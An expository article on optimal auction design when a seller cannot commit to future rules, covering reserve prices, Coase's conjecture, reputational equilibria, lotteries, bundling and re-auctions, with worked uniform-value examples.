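# Optimal auctions when the seller cannot commit

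## What the optimal auction asks the seller to promise

An optimal auction is the selling procedure that earns a seller the highest expected revenue when she does not know how much the buyers would pay. Economists worked out its form around 1980 for a seller with one object and a fixed number of buyers, and in the simplest cases it is an ordinary auction with a minimum price. The result assumes full commitment, meaning that the seller fixes all her rules, present and future, before she hears from any buyer and keeps to them whatever happens. Later work drops this assumption and studies what a seller can earn when she can keep some promises but not others, and the buyers know which.

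### Auctions with private values

A buyer has a private value when he knows what the good is worth to him and would not change his mind if he learned what others think. A collector who wants a painting because he enjoys looking at it has a private value. His value would not be private if he wanted the painting because he suspected it was an old master, since he might infer from a rival's low bid that it is a copy. The basic theory also assumes that the buyers' values are statistically independent and that everyone cares only about expected gains.

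The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the standard formats. In an ascending (English) auction, bids rise until nobody will go higher. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid.

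Bidding is easy under the second-price rule because a bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays if he wins. He can do no better than bid his value. If the good is worth 0.7 to him, bidding 0.6 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 0.6 and 0.7, and then he misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 0.8 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between 0.7 and 0.8, and then he overpays. For the same reason, a bidder in an ascending auction can do no better than stay in until the price reaches his value. In a first-price auction, bidders have to bid below their values, by an amount that depends on how the others bid. William Vickrey nonetheless showed in 1961 that all these formats give the same expected revenue when bidders look alike beforehand.

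Suppose each of two bidders is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the good is worth nothing to the seller. In a second-price auction, the price is the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. In a first-price auction, each bidder bids half his value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller again expects 1/3.

### Why turning buyers away raises revenue

Now let the seller refuse any bid below a reserve price r. In the second-price format, bidders with values above r still bid their values, and the reserve matters in two situations. Both values fall below r with probability r². The seller then keeps the good and forgoes a price that would have averaged r/3. Exactly one value falls below r with probability 2r(1 − r), and then the winner pays r, where without the reserve he would have paid r/2 on average. Expected revenue is therefore

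1/3 + r²(1 − r) − r³/3,

which is highest at r = 1/2, where it equals 5/12. This is 25 percent more than the seller earns without a reserve.

*Optimal Auctions* (Riley and Samuelson, 1981) gives this example and explains why it generalises. For a small reserve r, the loss is of order r³ and the gain is of order r², so some reserve above the seller's own value always benefits the seller. The best reserve does not depend on the number of buyers. In the first-price format, it raises the bid of a buyer with value v to v/2 + 1/(8v), so a buyer with value 1 bids 5/8 instead of 1/2. The buyers' combined expected surplus falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Half of the difference goes to the seller, and the other half is lost because the good sometimes stays unsold.

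Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved that no procedure can beat 5/12, even with entry fees, lotteries or payments to losers. The proof begins with the revelation principle. In any auction, a bidder's strategy turns his value into an action, and the rules turn actions into an outcome. The seller could instead ask bidders for their values and carry out their strategies for them. Lying to her would then amount to playing a different strategy in the original auction, which by assumption would not benefit him. The search can therefore be limited to mechanisms in which bidders report honestly. This step fails if the seller can react later to what she hears, as she can with repeat customers.

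The proof then works out what the seller gains from serving each value. Write F(v) for the probability that a buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) for the density at v. Think of one buyer and a posted price. Lowering the price just far enough to bring in value v earns v from that type of buyer. But all the types with higher values, a share 1 − F(v), now pay slightly less too. Per unit of extra sales, the seller's net gain is

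v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

the virtual value. The term she subtracts reflects information rent, the surplus that higher-value buyers keep because she cannot tell them apart from lower ones. Myerson showed that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the good, provided that a buyer with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing.

A distribution is regular if the virtual value rises with v, and the uniform, exponential and normal distributions all are, as Shah notes in lecture slides from the University of Toronto. With regular distributions, the optimal auction gives the good to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that exceeds the seller's own value for the good. The winner pays the lowest value with which he would still have won. When all bidders' values come from the same distribution, this is a second-price auction whose reserve is the point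 where the virtual value equals the seller's own value. A first-price auction with the same reserve earns as much. When the distributions differ, the optimal auction may pass over the bidder with the highest value.

In the two-bidder example the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is negative below 1/2. A bidder with value 0.3 would pay something for the good, yet his virtual value is −0.4, because selling to him would reduce what the seller can charge bidders with higher values. An auction with no reserve earns 1/3, which is the sum of 5/12 from winners with values above 1/2 and −1/12 from winners with values below it. In Myerson's example, a single buyer has a value anywhere between 0 and 100. If the seller were sure to sell, she would get nothing, since any positive bid would win. If she refuses to sell for less than 50, her expected revenue is 25.

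### When nobody bids

With probability 1/4, both buyers' values are below 1/2 and the auction ends without a bid. The optimal auction then requires the seller to keep the object permanently, even though it is worthless to her and worth something to both buyers.

She has also learned that each value is below 1/2, since only those bidders stay silent, so she now believes that each value is uniform on [0,1/2]. This is the original problem at half the scale. The virtual value under the new belief is 2v − 1/2, the best reserve is 1/4, and a new auction would bring in 5/24, while keeping her promise brings in nothing. Serving weaker bidders no longer means leaving more rent to bidders above 1/2, so the virtual value of a bidder at 0.3 has risen from −0.4 to 0.1.

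A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the seller makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, describe optimal selling mechanisms in general as time-inconsistent and credit Ronald Coase with first observing the problem, in 1972, for a monopolist who sells a durable good. Sellers do put unsold items up for auction again, and Skreta (2013), in *Optimal Auction Design under Non-Commitment*, cites Robert Porter's finding that this happened with 46.8 percent of the oil and gas tracts on which the high bid had been rejected.

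If the second auction came as a complete surprise, and no one discounted later payoffs, the seller would earn 5/12 + (1/4)(5/24), or about 0.47. Bidders who expect a second auction, however, may wait for it. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 expects his rival to bid now whenever the rival's value exceeds 1/2. If he bids now, he pays 1/2 when the rival does not bid and the rival's value when it lies between 0.5 and 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.055. If he waits, then with probability 1/2 the rival does not bid either, and he wins the second auction at an average price of 5/16, so his expected gain is about 0.144. Without discounting, every bidder with a value up to about 0.93 would prefer to wait, so the seller would lose most of the first-auction bids she expected from bidders with values above 1/2.

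As early as 1981, Riley and Samuelson noted that a seller who receives no bids has a reason to lower her reserve price and hold a second round, and that she earns less if buyers expect her to do so.

Predicting what will happen instead requires an equilibrium concept that rules out empty promises. Sequential rationality means that each player's plan is the best one for him at every later point, given what he then believes. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium combines sequentially rational strategies with beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule. (Bayes' rule doesn't apply after an event that the strategies gave zero probability, so the theorist has to specify the belief separately.) "Reserve of 1/2, then withdraw the good" is not an equilibrium because the seller would rather hold another auction. "Reserve of 1/2, then 1/4, with everyone above 1/2 bidding at once" is not one either,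 because a bidder with value 0.6 would rather wait. In equilibrium, the bidders' decisions to wait must be optimal given the seller's next reserve, and that reserve must be optimal given who waits. If everyone with a value below 0.8 waits, for instance, she will believe that values are uniform on [0,0.8] and set her second reserve at 0.4. Solving the two-period case gives the cutoff that is consistent with the prices that follow it.

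The temptation to wait depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of money received next period. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, point out that discounting can also represent the risk that the game stops before the next round. For the bidder with value 0.6, waiting is worth 0.144δ, so he bids at once only if δ is below about 0.38. A bidder with a value of exactly 1/2 gains nothing by bidding now, so he waits for any δ above zero.

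### The promises a seller may be unable to keep

Theorists have studied the promise to withhold an unsold good more than any other. *Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formulation, in which the seller is bound by today's auction and reserve but may choose a new reserve tomorrow. Her commitment weakens as the time between auctions shrinks, because buyers lose less by waiting.

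A seller may also be unable to ignore what she has learned. In the example, bidders below 1/2 pool by staying silent, so she cannot tell them apart, while bidders above 1/2 separate because each bid reveals a value. Separation does not hurt a buyer unless he meets the seller again, when she can use his bid to set the next price. Doval and Skreta (2018) explain in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that a buyer who expects this may misreport from the beginning. The problem comes from what the seller observes. Skreta notes that if the seller could hire an intermediary to run the mechanism and tell her nothing, the full-commitment solution would still work.

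Both of these promises concern later dealings, but other models weaken the seller's commitment to the rules of the current auction. Myerson's seller fixes her rules before she hears any messages. Suppose instead that she sets the terms after two bidders report values of 0.9 and 0.6. She would like to charge the first bidder 0.9, and if he expects that, he will not report 0.9. Liu and colleagues mention two models of this kind. In McAdams and Schwarz's model, the seller can keep asking for further rounds of offers, and in Vartiainen's, the mechanism only carries messages to her.

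Even when the rules are settled, the seller may secretly break them. In a sealed-bid second-price auction with bids of 0.9 and 0.6, the winner owes 0.6. But if only the seller sees the bids, she can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was 0.85 and charge him that instead. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit from breaking the rules without at least one bidder detecting it.

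Which of these promises a seller can keep depends on who can enforce them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the legal environment might hold her to the agreed terms of a sale in progress. It is harder to see who would enforce a promise never to sell.

### Why 5/12 is a ceiling

Theorists measure the loss from a missing promise against the commitment benchmark, which is the highest expected revenue under full commitment (5/12 in the example). A seller with full commitment can always do at least as well as one without it, because she can write into her rules in advance whatever the uncommitted seller would do in equilibrium in each situation. The buyers then face the same consequences and have no reason to behave differently. Doval and Skreta make the same point in terms of constraints. Both sellers must give buyers a reason to take part and to report honestly, but the seller with limited commitment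 must also find her own later choices worth making, and an extra constraint cannot raise the maximum revenue.

The ceiling holds even though the uncommitted seller may get several chances to sell. A sale next period can be treated as a sale today that goes through with probability δ, with the payment scaled in the same way. Any equilibrium with a second auction is then equivalent to a one-shot mechanism in which no bidder gains by imitating a bidder with another value, so Myerson's limit of 5/12 applies. The surprise auction's revenue of 0.47 exceeds that limit, so this argument also shows that it cannot be an equilibrium.

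Devanur and colleagues generalise a 1984 proof by Baron and Besanko to show that a seller who offers the same buyer a new unit every period cannot earn more per period than the best one-shot mechanism would. The proof constructs a lottery that draws one period at random, with probability proportional to its discounted weight, plays the equilibrium up to that period, and keeps only that period's outcome. If the repeated game earned more per period than the best one-shot mechanism, so would this lottery, which is impossible because the lottery is itself a one-shot mechanism.

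A seller who can keep to the rules of today's auction can always set no reserve and sell at once, which earns 1/3 in the example. Being unable to promise anything about tomorrow therefore lowers her revenue by at most 1/12, a fifth of the benchmark. This limit is not guaranteed for a seller who cannot keep to today's rules.

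## One buyer and a seller who can cut the price later

With a single buyer, the optimal auction is a posted price. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the good is worth nothing to the seller, she posts a price of 1/2 and her expected revenue is 1/4, the commitment benchmark. This is Myerson's single-buyer example on a smaller scale. Extra periods would not raise her revenue because, as Doval and Skreta note, a seller with full commitment would post the same price in every period.

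The seller needs to keep her promise never to charge less than 1/2, even though charging 1/4 after a refusal would earn her 1/8 on average.

### Two chances to sell

Suppose there are two periods, and the seller can commit to today's price but not to tomorrow's. A buyer with a higher value loses more by waiting, so the buyer accepts today if his value is above some cutoff c and refuses otherwise. After a refusal, the seller believes his value is uniform on [0,c]. The buyer then accepts a price p with probability (c − p)/c, so the seller's best price is c/2.

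The buyer foresees this. At the cutoff, he must be indifferent between paying today's price p₁ and waiting for c/2:

c − p₁ = δ(c − c/2), which gives p₁ = c(1 − δ/2).

The seller sells today with probability 1 − c. She sells tomorrow, at c/2, if the value lies between c/2 and c. Her expected revenue is

(1 − c) × c(1 − δ/2) + δ × (c/2) × (c/2).

This is highest at c = (2 − δ)/(4 − 3δ), where it equals (2 − δ)²/(4(4 − 3δ)).

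| δ | Cutoff | First price | Second price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.465 | 0.423 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

As δ rises from 0 to 1, revenue falls from the benchmark of 1/4 to 2/9 at δ = 2/3, a loss of one ninth, and then rises back to 1/4. At δ = 0 the buyer gains nothing by waiting, so the later price cut doesn't reduce revenue. At δ = 1 the seller can set a first price that the buyer will always reject and sell only in the second period. She has no commitment problem then, because there is no third period in which she could cut the price again, and she loses nothing by waiting.

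Virtual values explain why the low point comes at 2/3. Revenue is again the expected virtual value, 2v − 1, of the buyers served, with later sales discounted. The benchmark serves everyone above 1/2 immediately. The seller without commitment serves buyers between 1/2 and c late, and she also serves buyers between c/2 and 1/2, whose virtual values are negative. Together these second-period sales contribute

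δ × (c/4) × (3c − 2).

This is negative when c is below 2/3, so greater patience gives more weight to sales that reduce her revenue on balance. Greater patience helps if c is above 2/3, because the expression is then positive. At δ = 2/3 the cutoff is also 2/3, so the second-period sales contribute nothing. The whole loss of 1/36 is then the virtual value of the buyers with values between 1/2 and 2/3, whom she fails to serve in the first period.

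### No last period

A patient seller does well in this example only because the second period is the last, which makes her price in that period final. Without this deadline, she could always cut the price again.

Coase considered this case in 1972, using the example of a landowner. Once the owner has sold part of the land at a high price, he can make more money by selling some of the rest. That lowers the value of the plots already sold, but the loss "would fall on them [the earlier buyers], not on him", as Coase writes in a passage that Doval and Skreta quote. Coase conjectured that a monopolist who can revise the price frequently loses all monopoly power, and that the price drops quickly to marginal cost. The argument also applies to a single buyer of unknown value, because the probability that this buyer accepts a price replaces the share of many buyers who would accept it.

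The uniform example shows the conjecture at work. Write s for √(1 − δ), and suppose the buyer accepts any price up to s times his value. The seller's best response, when the highest remaining value is c, is to set a price that brings the cutoff down to c/(1 + s). A buyer at the cutoff c can then pay sc today or sc/(1 + s) tomorrow. Buying today gives him c(1 − s). Waiting gives him (1 − s²) × c/(1 + s), which is the same amount, so his rule is optimal too. The seller's revenue is

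s/(2(1 + s)).

The seller earns the benchmark of 1/4 at δ = 0. At δ = 0.9 she earns 0.12, about half of what she earns with a two-period deadline. At δ = 0.99 she earns 0.045, and her opening price is only 0.09. When offers come this often, the buyer loses little by refusing, so she has to offer a price close to the low ones he expects soon.

This equilibrium is stationary, meaning the buyer's decision depends only on the current price, not on the seller's past behavior. Liu and colleagues credit Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985) and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) with proving that every stationary equilibrium satisfies Coase's conjecture. Whether other equilibria exist depends on the lowest value the buyer might have.

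There is a gap if the buyer's lowest possible value is strictly above what the good is worth to the seller. Suppose the good is worth nothing to her, the buyer's value is 2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. With full commitment she would charge 2 and earn 1.6. Without it, she can always sell for certain at a price of 1, and she prefers to once she believes the probability of the high value is below 1/2. In general, this threshold is the ratio of the low value to the high one. The game therefore ends after a limited number of refusals, and working back from the end leaves only one equilibrium path.

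Doval and Skreta give a formula for the prices along this path. If n price cuts are still to come, the seller charges the low value plus a fraction 1 − δⁿ of the difference between the two values. In the example she charges 1.19, then 1.10, then 1. A buyer with value 2 is indifferent among the three, since each is worth 0.81 to him today. He accepts the first price with probability 3/4, just enough that a refusal lowers the seller's probability of the high value from 0.8 to 0.5. Her revenue is 1.074, only slightly more than the 1 she could get by charging the low price immediately, and the difference disappears as δ approaches 1. In the gap case, where the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's cost, the price therefore falls to that lowest value.

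There is no gap when, for example, the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1] and the good is worthless to the seller. At any positive price she charges, the buyer's value may be above zero but too low for him to accept. However many times he refuses, she never reaches a price at which she is certain to sell and end the game, so the backward argument has no starting point.

### Restoring the monopoly price with a threat

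Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that, besides the stationary equilibria, the no-gap case has what they called reputational equilibria, in which the buyer's willingness to pay depends on the seller's record. The seller starts with a high price and lowers it slowly. If she departs from this schedule, the buyer expects her to behave from then on as in the stationary equilibrium, and he refuses anything but a very low price. As the time between offers shrinks, reputational equilibria can give her any profit between zero and the full monopoly profit.

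The seller cannot hold the price at 1/2 forever. A buyer who has refused 1/2 will not pay it later, so keeping the price there would earn her nothing, while even the low prices of the stationary equilibrium would earn her something. Her price schedule has to keep falling so that she always gains more by following it than by abandoning it.

Applying the gradual price paths from an example of Liu and colleagues to a single buyer shows how slowly the price can fall. If it falls at one ninth of the rate at which the players discount the future, a buyer at the cutoff is willing to pay 90 percent of his value. If the seller opens at 0.45, everyone with a value above 1/2 buys immediately, and her expected revenue is about 0.245, or 98 percent of the benchmark. After any refusal, she can expect about 8 percent of the highest remaining value by staying on the schedule. Abandoning it would bring her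 s/(2(1 + s)) times that value, which is less than 8 percent once δ exceeds roughly 0.96. With still more frequent offers, she can sustain a slower schedule, and her revenue comes closer to 1/4.

The threat works because frequent price revision leaves the seller with very little profit in the stationary equilibrium. The lower that profit, the easier it is to keep her to the schedule. In a variant by Wolitzky (2010) that Liu and colleagues mention, the seller cannot even commit to delivering the good. No trade is always an equilibrium in that variant, so the punishment is zero profit, and she can earn the full commitment profit without making very frequent offers.

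It is less clear how much weight these equilibria deserve. They require the buyer to treat a single unscheduled discount as a sign that prices are about to collapse, and nothing in the model makes him do so. The same seller and buyer, equally patient, could just as well be in the stationary equilibrium, where she earns almost nothing. The result also depends on the lowest possible value being exactly 0. If it were 0.01, there would be a gap, every equilibrium would be stationary, and the threat would no longer be available. Ausubel and Deneckere showed that the seller's best equilibrium is not necessarily a limit of equilibria of games with finitely many periods, so it may not resemble what happens with a distant deadline. The threat is weaker with several competing buyers, because a seller who abandons her schedule can still hold an auction.

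### Can a lottery do better than a price?

So far the seller has been limited to naming prices. *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2023) points out that the formal proofs of Coase's conjecture, by Stokey (1981) and the two groups already named, rely on the same restriction. The restriction does not hurt a seller with full commitment, since a posted price is optimal for her. Without commitment, she might want a more elaborate mechanism, because how she sells today affects what she learns and therefore what she will charge tomorrow.

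In 2006, Skreta studied this question with a finite number of periods and a continuum of possible values. She showed that posted prices are optimal when the seller can offer any menu of probabilities and payments and sees which option the buyer chooses. But in the published version of their general paper (2022), Doval and Skreta prove that with two periods and δ close enough to 1, a seller can do strictly better than with the best posted prices. They assume that virtual values rise strictly with v and that the lowest value is zero.

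The uniform example with δ = 0.9 shows where the improvement comes from. With posted prices, the cutoff is 0.846, so buyers with values between 1/2 and 0.846 wait even though their virtual values are positive. If the seller served more of them today, she would infer a lower value from a refusal and cut tomorrow's price further.

Suppose she instead offers a choice between buying for certain at about 0.461 and entering a lottery for a 0.36 chance to buy at 0.40. Buyers with values above 0.9 take the certain sale, those between 0.4 and 0.9 enter the lottery, and the rest do neither. If the good remains unsold, the seller doesn't know whether the buyer stayed out or entered and lost. The buyer could well have a fairly high value, and 0.45 is an optimal second price. Compared with posted prices, she sells more often today (with probability 0.28 instead of 0.154) and charges more tomorrow (0.45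 instead of 0.423). Her revenue rises from 0.2327 to 0.2347, which recovers a little over a tenth of what she loses by lacking commitment.

The lottery works only if the seller cannot see who entered. If she could, she would infer that a buyer who stayed out had a value below 0.4, and she would offer him the good for 0.20. A buyer with value 0.6 would then gain 0.36 by staying out and 0.158 by entering, so the lottery would no longer attract buyers.

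The two results differ because the seller observes different things in each model. In Skreta's 2006 model, the seller observes the buyer's message, so a buyer who can end up with different outcomes must choose each of them himself, and he must be indifferent between them. In the later model, the buyer sends his message privately to the mechanism, and the seller observes only what the mechanism announces and whether there was a sale. The buyer must then prefer his lottery as a whole to the alternatives, but he need not be indifferent between its outcomes. In the example, a buyer with value 0.6 gains 0.2 if he wins and 0.135 if he loses and buys tomorrow. Doval and Skreta's general theorem, which treats the seller's posterior belief as part of the mechanism's design, makes it possible to search over such arrangements.

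In an August 2020 draft of the paper, Doval and Skreta looked for the best mechanism among those that leave the seller with a single belief whenever trade is delayed. They compared posted prices with two older proposals from industrial economics. Denicolò and Garella had suggested proportional rationing in 1999, in which every buyer willing to pay the price has the same chance of being served. Nocke and Peitz had studied clearance sales in 2007, in which a high price guarantees the good and a low one does not, as in the example above. For uniform values, Doval and Skreta found that posted prices were best except when δ was close to 1, and that proportional rationing was never best. The published paper omits this comparison and does not solve for the optimal mechanism, but it keeps the proof that a patient seller would abandon posted prices for a scheme with the structure of a clearance sale.

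With two periods, a seller who observes less can earn at least as much. The 2020 draft cites a model by Correia-da-Silva in which the seller learns only whether the good is still unsold. Her revenue in that model is at least as high as in Doval and Skreta's, where it is at least as high as in Skreta's. The ranking may not hold with more periods, because a seller who can use lotteries now can also use them later, which gives her more ways to depart from the plan that was best at the start.

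For an unlimited horizon, the answer is known when the buyer has one of two possible values. Doval and Skreta's 2024 paper on durable goods shows that posted prices can implement every equilibrium outcome, even though the seller may use any mechanism. She therefore does no better or worse than if she could only post a price each period, and Coase's conjecture applies to her in full. The outcome is essentially unique if there is a gap. Doval and Skreta note that posted prices still suffice without a gap, but there are many equilibria, as in Ausubel and Deneckere's model.

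The example with values 1 and 2 suggests why lotteries add nothing here. At the opening price of 1.19, the high-value buyer is indifferent and accepts with probability 3/4. The seller could instead ask him for his value and sell him the good at 1.19 with probability 3/4. Trade, payments and beliefs would be the same, because the buyer's own randomising already keeps a refusal from being too informative. With a continuum of values and a posted price, every buyer except the one at the cutoff has a strict preference, so any randomising has to come from the mechanism.

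### A seller with many goods

Lotteries recover little of the lost revenue, and reputational equilibria require a cooperative buyer. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, finds a stronger remedy for a seller with many different goods to offer the same buyer. The buyer's value for each of K goods is independently either high (b), with probability q, or low (ℓ). In each period the seller offers a set of separately priced bundles of the remaining goods, and the buyer takes one bundle or waits. The seller cannot commit to any future offer. Her costs are zero and ℓ is positive, so there is a gap between her cost and the buyer's lowest value for each good.

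With one good, her revenue would fall to ℓ as δ approached 1. With many, the outcome depends on how the number of goods compares with the players' patience. Write μ for the average value of a good, ℓ + q(b − ℓ). Whitmeyer proves two limits, which hold in every equilibrium:

- If K(1 − δ) grows without bound, revenue per good approaches μ and the buyer's gain per good approaches zero.
- If (1 − δ)e^(AK) approaches zero, where A is a constant that depends only on ℓ, b and q, revenue per good approaches ℓ and the buyer keeps μ − ℓ.

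In the earlier example, the buyer values a good at 2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and a seller with full commitment earns 1.6 from a single good. With a hundred such goods, the buyer's total value averages 180, with a standard deviation of only 4. The seller can offer all the goods together for slightly less than 180 and be fairly sure of a sale. She needed commitment because she had to turn away low-value buyers to charge high-value buyers more, and she no longer has to do that. As the number of goods grows, her revenue per good approaches 1.8, which is more than she would earn with full commitment by selling each good separately.

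The buyer could still refuse the bundle in the hope of a better offer, and this is where patience matters. Suppose he expects the seller to sell the goods separately at prices near ℓ. Waiting one period for those prices costs him a fraction 1 − δ of his expected gain, so he would pay about

ℓ + (1 − δ)(μ − ℓ)

per good to have the whole bundle today. This is slightly more than the seller would earn by selling separately. The amount he would pay varies little from one buyer to another, with a standard deviation per good of order (1 − δ)/√K. When K is large, she can therefore ask for a little more than ℓ per good and be almost certain that he accepts, and if he refuses she can go back to her original plan. Low prices for separate goods cannot be an equilibrium, because she would break away from them in this manner.

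Whitmeyer rules out every other equilibrium with low revenue by using a cautious average of the buyer's value per good, which gives extra weight to low values, with the amount set by a parameter λ. Under the seller's initial beliefs, the cautious average is at most λb²/(8K) below μ, and her revenue per good is at most b(log t + 2)/t below the cautious average, where t = λ(1 − δ)b. The first gap is small if λ is small relative to K, and the second is small if λ is large relative to 1/(1 − δ). Both conditions can hold only if K is much larger than 1/(1 − δ), which is the condition in the theorem.

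Bundling fails when offers come so quickly that the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting, even through a very long series of refusals. A buyer who values every good highly can then imitate one who values every good at ℓ. Buyers with such uniformly low values are extremely rare when K is large, so the seller is slow to believe she has met one. But she cannot rule it out, and she is willing to sell to him at ℓ per good. Whitmeyer bounds what she can earn above ℓ by working through the possible inventories and beliefs one step at a time. A purchase can leave a smaller problem of the same kind, and a refusal can make it more likely that all the remaining values are low. Each step adds an error proportional to 1 − δ, and over all the steps the errors grow by at most a factor exponential in K, so the proof requires 1 − δ to shrink faster than e^(−AK).

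The two conditions leave a wide range uncovered. If 1 − δ equals 1/K², for instance, then K(1 − δ) goes to zero while (1 − δ)e^(AK) grows without bound, so neither limit applies. The argument for full extraction also relies on independent values. If one common factor, such as the buyer's wealth, made all the values high or all of them low, adding goods would not make the total easier to predict.

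Having many goods is not enough if the seller negotiates over each one separately. Whitmeyer compares the joint negotiation with K separate ones, where what happens with one good cannot affect the offers for another. As δ approaches 1, revenue per good in the separate negotiations falls to ℓ, even when K(1 − δ) grows without bound. In the example, this limit is 1 per good instead of 1.8.

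## An auction that can be held a second time

A seller who cannot promise to withhold an unsold good can cut her price, and when there are several buyers, she can also make them compete again. Skreta (2015) worked out the most such a seller can earn.

The setting is Myerson's, with a good that is worth nothing to the seller and a second period in which the bidders' values stay the same. At the start of each period, the seller proposes a mechanism, which can be an auction, a lottery, a schedule of fees or any other rule that turns the bidders' actions into payments and chances of getting the good. She must carry out that period's mechanism, but if the good is unsold after period 1, she chooses a new one based on everything she has seen the bidders do. The game ends after period 2 whether or not the good has been sold.

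Earlier work, such as *Sequentially Optimal Auctions* (McAfee and Vincent, 1997), let the seller choose only her reserve prices. Skreta found that the wider choice does not increase the seller's revenue when the bidders' values all come from the same distribution. The seller can run an ordinary first-price or second-price auction in each period, with a lower reserve the second time, and no other equilibrium would earn her more.

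### Why weak bidders stay silent

Since the revelation principle does not apply to period 1, Skreta works with outcomes instead of reports. An outcome specifies, for every combination of values, each bidder's payment and his discounted probability of getting the good. In any equilibrium, no bidder can gain by acting as if he had a different value, and no bidder can expect to lose by taking part. The second mechanism must also be Myerson's optimal auction given the seller's beliefs at that point. The highest revenue that meets these conditions is an upper limit on equilibrium revenue, and the proof ends by finding an equilibrium that reaches it.

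The conditions make it expensive for the seller to learn bidders' values before selling to them. Suppose she wants a bidder with value 0.6 to reveal his value in period 1, although she does not plan to sell to him until period 2. Once she knows his value, she will charge him close to 0.6, so he loses the information rent he could have kept by hiding it, and she has to compensate him in advance. But if she pays bidders who report 0.6, a bidder with value 0.2 can also report 0.6, collect the money and decline to buy.

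Skreta proves a general result behind this. Suppose the bidders in some range of values are split between two actions in period 1, and the seller responds to the two actions differently in period 2. Then almost every bidder in that range must be indifferent between the actions, and both must give him the same total probability of getting the good, with the period 2 probability discounted. An action that leads to a tougher auction in period 2 must therefore come with a better chance of winning in period 1. The seller would like to know more about weak bidders so that she could sell to them less often, since their virtual values are negative. But knowing more does not let her sell to them less often overall, because she has to make up in period 1 for any sales she avoids in period 2.

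The seller therefore does best to pool all bidders with values below some cutoff. Merging two actions changes nothing if they lead to the same auction tomorrow, and removes the need for compensating sales today if they lead to different ones.

Pooling also keeps tomorrow's reserve as high as possible for a given cutoff. In the uniform example, if everyone with a value below 2/3 stays silent, the seller's best reserve tomorrow is 1/3. If half of the bidders between 1/2 and 2/3 did something else, a silent bidder would be less likely to have a high value, and her best reserve would drop to 0.29, further from the 1/2 she would have liked to promise.

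Lotteries do not help her either. Once the cutoff is fixed, revenue is linear in the probability that she keeps the good when everyone is silent, so no lottery beats the better of keeping it for certain and selling it for certain. The lottery that helped a patient seller with one buyer would fail here because the seller here sees every action. Bidders above the cutoff can reveal their values without reducing her revenue, because she sells the good today and has no later auction in which to use the information.

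### Why the second auction sells too often

The pooled bidders get a second auction if nobody bids in the first, and by the seller's own reckoning in period 1 that auction sells too often. Her reckoning then uses the ordinary virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). After a silence that rules out values above c, the virtual value becomes

v − (F(c) − F(v))/f(v),

which is higher by (1 − F(c))/f(v). The difference is the information rent of bidders above the cutoff, which the seller counts as a cost in period 1 and ignores in period 2, when she knows that no such bidders are left.

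With uniform values, the virtual value changes from 2v − 1 in period 1 to 2v − c in period 2, where c is the cutoff. If c is 2/3, she sells in period 2 to the highest bidder with a value above 1/3, even though values between 1/3 and 1/2 had negative virtual values in period 1.

The cutoff is the seller's only means of influencing what she will do later. A higher cutoff leaves stronger bidders in the second auction and so raises its reserve, but it also delays some sales. Suppose she raises the cutoff slightly above the commitment reserve of 1/2. The delay loses her almost no revenue, because a bidder with value 1/2 has a virtual value of zero. The higher reserve in the second auction excludes bidders with values near 1/4, whose virtual value is about −1/2, so she gains overall. Skreta shows in general that the best cutoff is never below the commitment reserve.

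### Two bidders with uniform values

The two-bidder example from the beginning, with its benchmark of 5/12, now has a full solution. Let c be the cutoff. If neither bidder bids today, the seller believes that both values are uniform on [0,c], and she sets tomorrow's reserve at c/2. The higher of the two values has density 2v. Her expected revenue is therefore the integral of 2v(2v − 1) from c to 1, plus δ times the same integral from c/2 to c. This comes to

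1/3 + c²(4 − 3δ)/4 − c³(8 − 7δ)/6.

Setting the derivative with respect to c equal to zero gives

c = (4 − 3δ)/(8 − 7δ),

and at this cutoff revenue is 1/3 + (4 − 3δ)³/(12(8 − 7δ)²).

The first reserve has to make a bidder with value c indifferent between bidding and waiting. Either choice matters to him only if his rival is silent, since a rival who bids has a higher value and wins. If he bids, he then pays the reserve. If he waits, he is sure to win the second auction, where he pays c/2 if the rival's value is below c/2 and the rival's value otherwise. The two cases are equally likely and the second averages 3c/4, so he expects to pay 5c/8 and to gain 3c/8. Discounted, this is worth 0.375δc today, and the seller must leave him that much. Her first reserve is therefore

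c(1 − 0.375δ).

At δ = 0.8 the cutoff is 2/3, the first reserve is about 0.467 and the second reserve is 1/3. Three events bring in money:

- Both bidders have values above 2/3, with probability 1/9. The price averages 7/9, which contributes 0.086.
- Exactly one does, with probability 4/9. He pays 0.467, which contributes 0.207.
- Neither does, with probability 4/9. The second auction is the original problem at two thirds of the scale, so it brings in (2/3)(5/12), or 0.278. Discounted and multiplied by its probability, this contributes 0.099.

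The total is 0.393, against 0.417 with full commitment.

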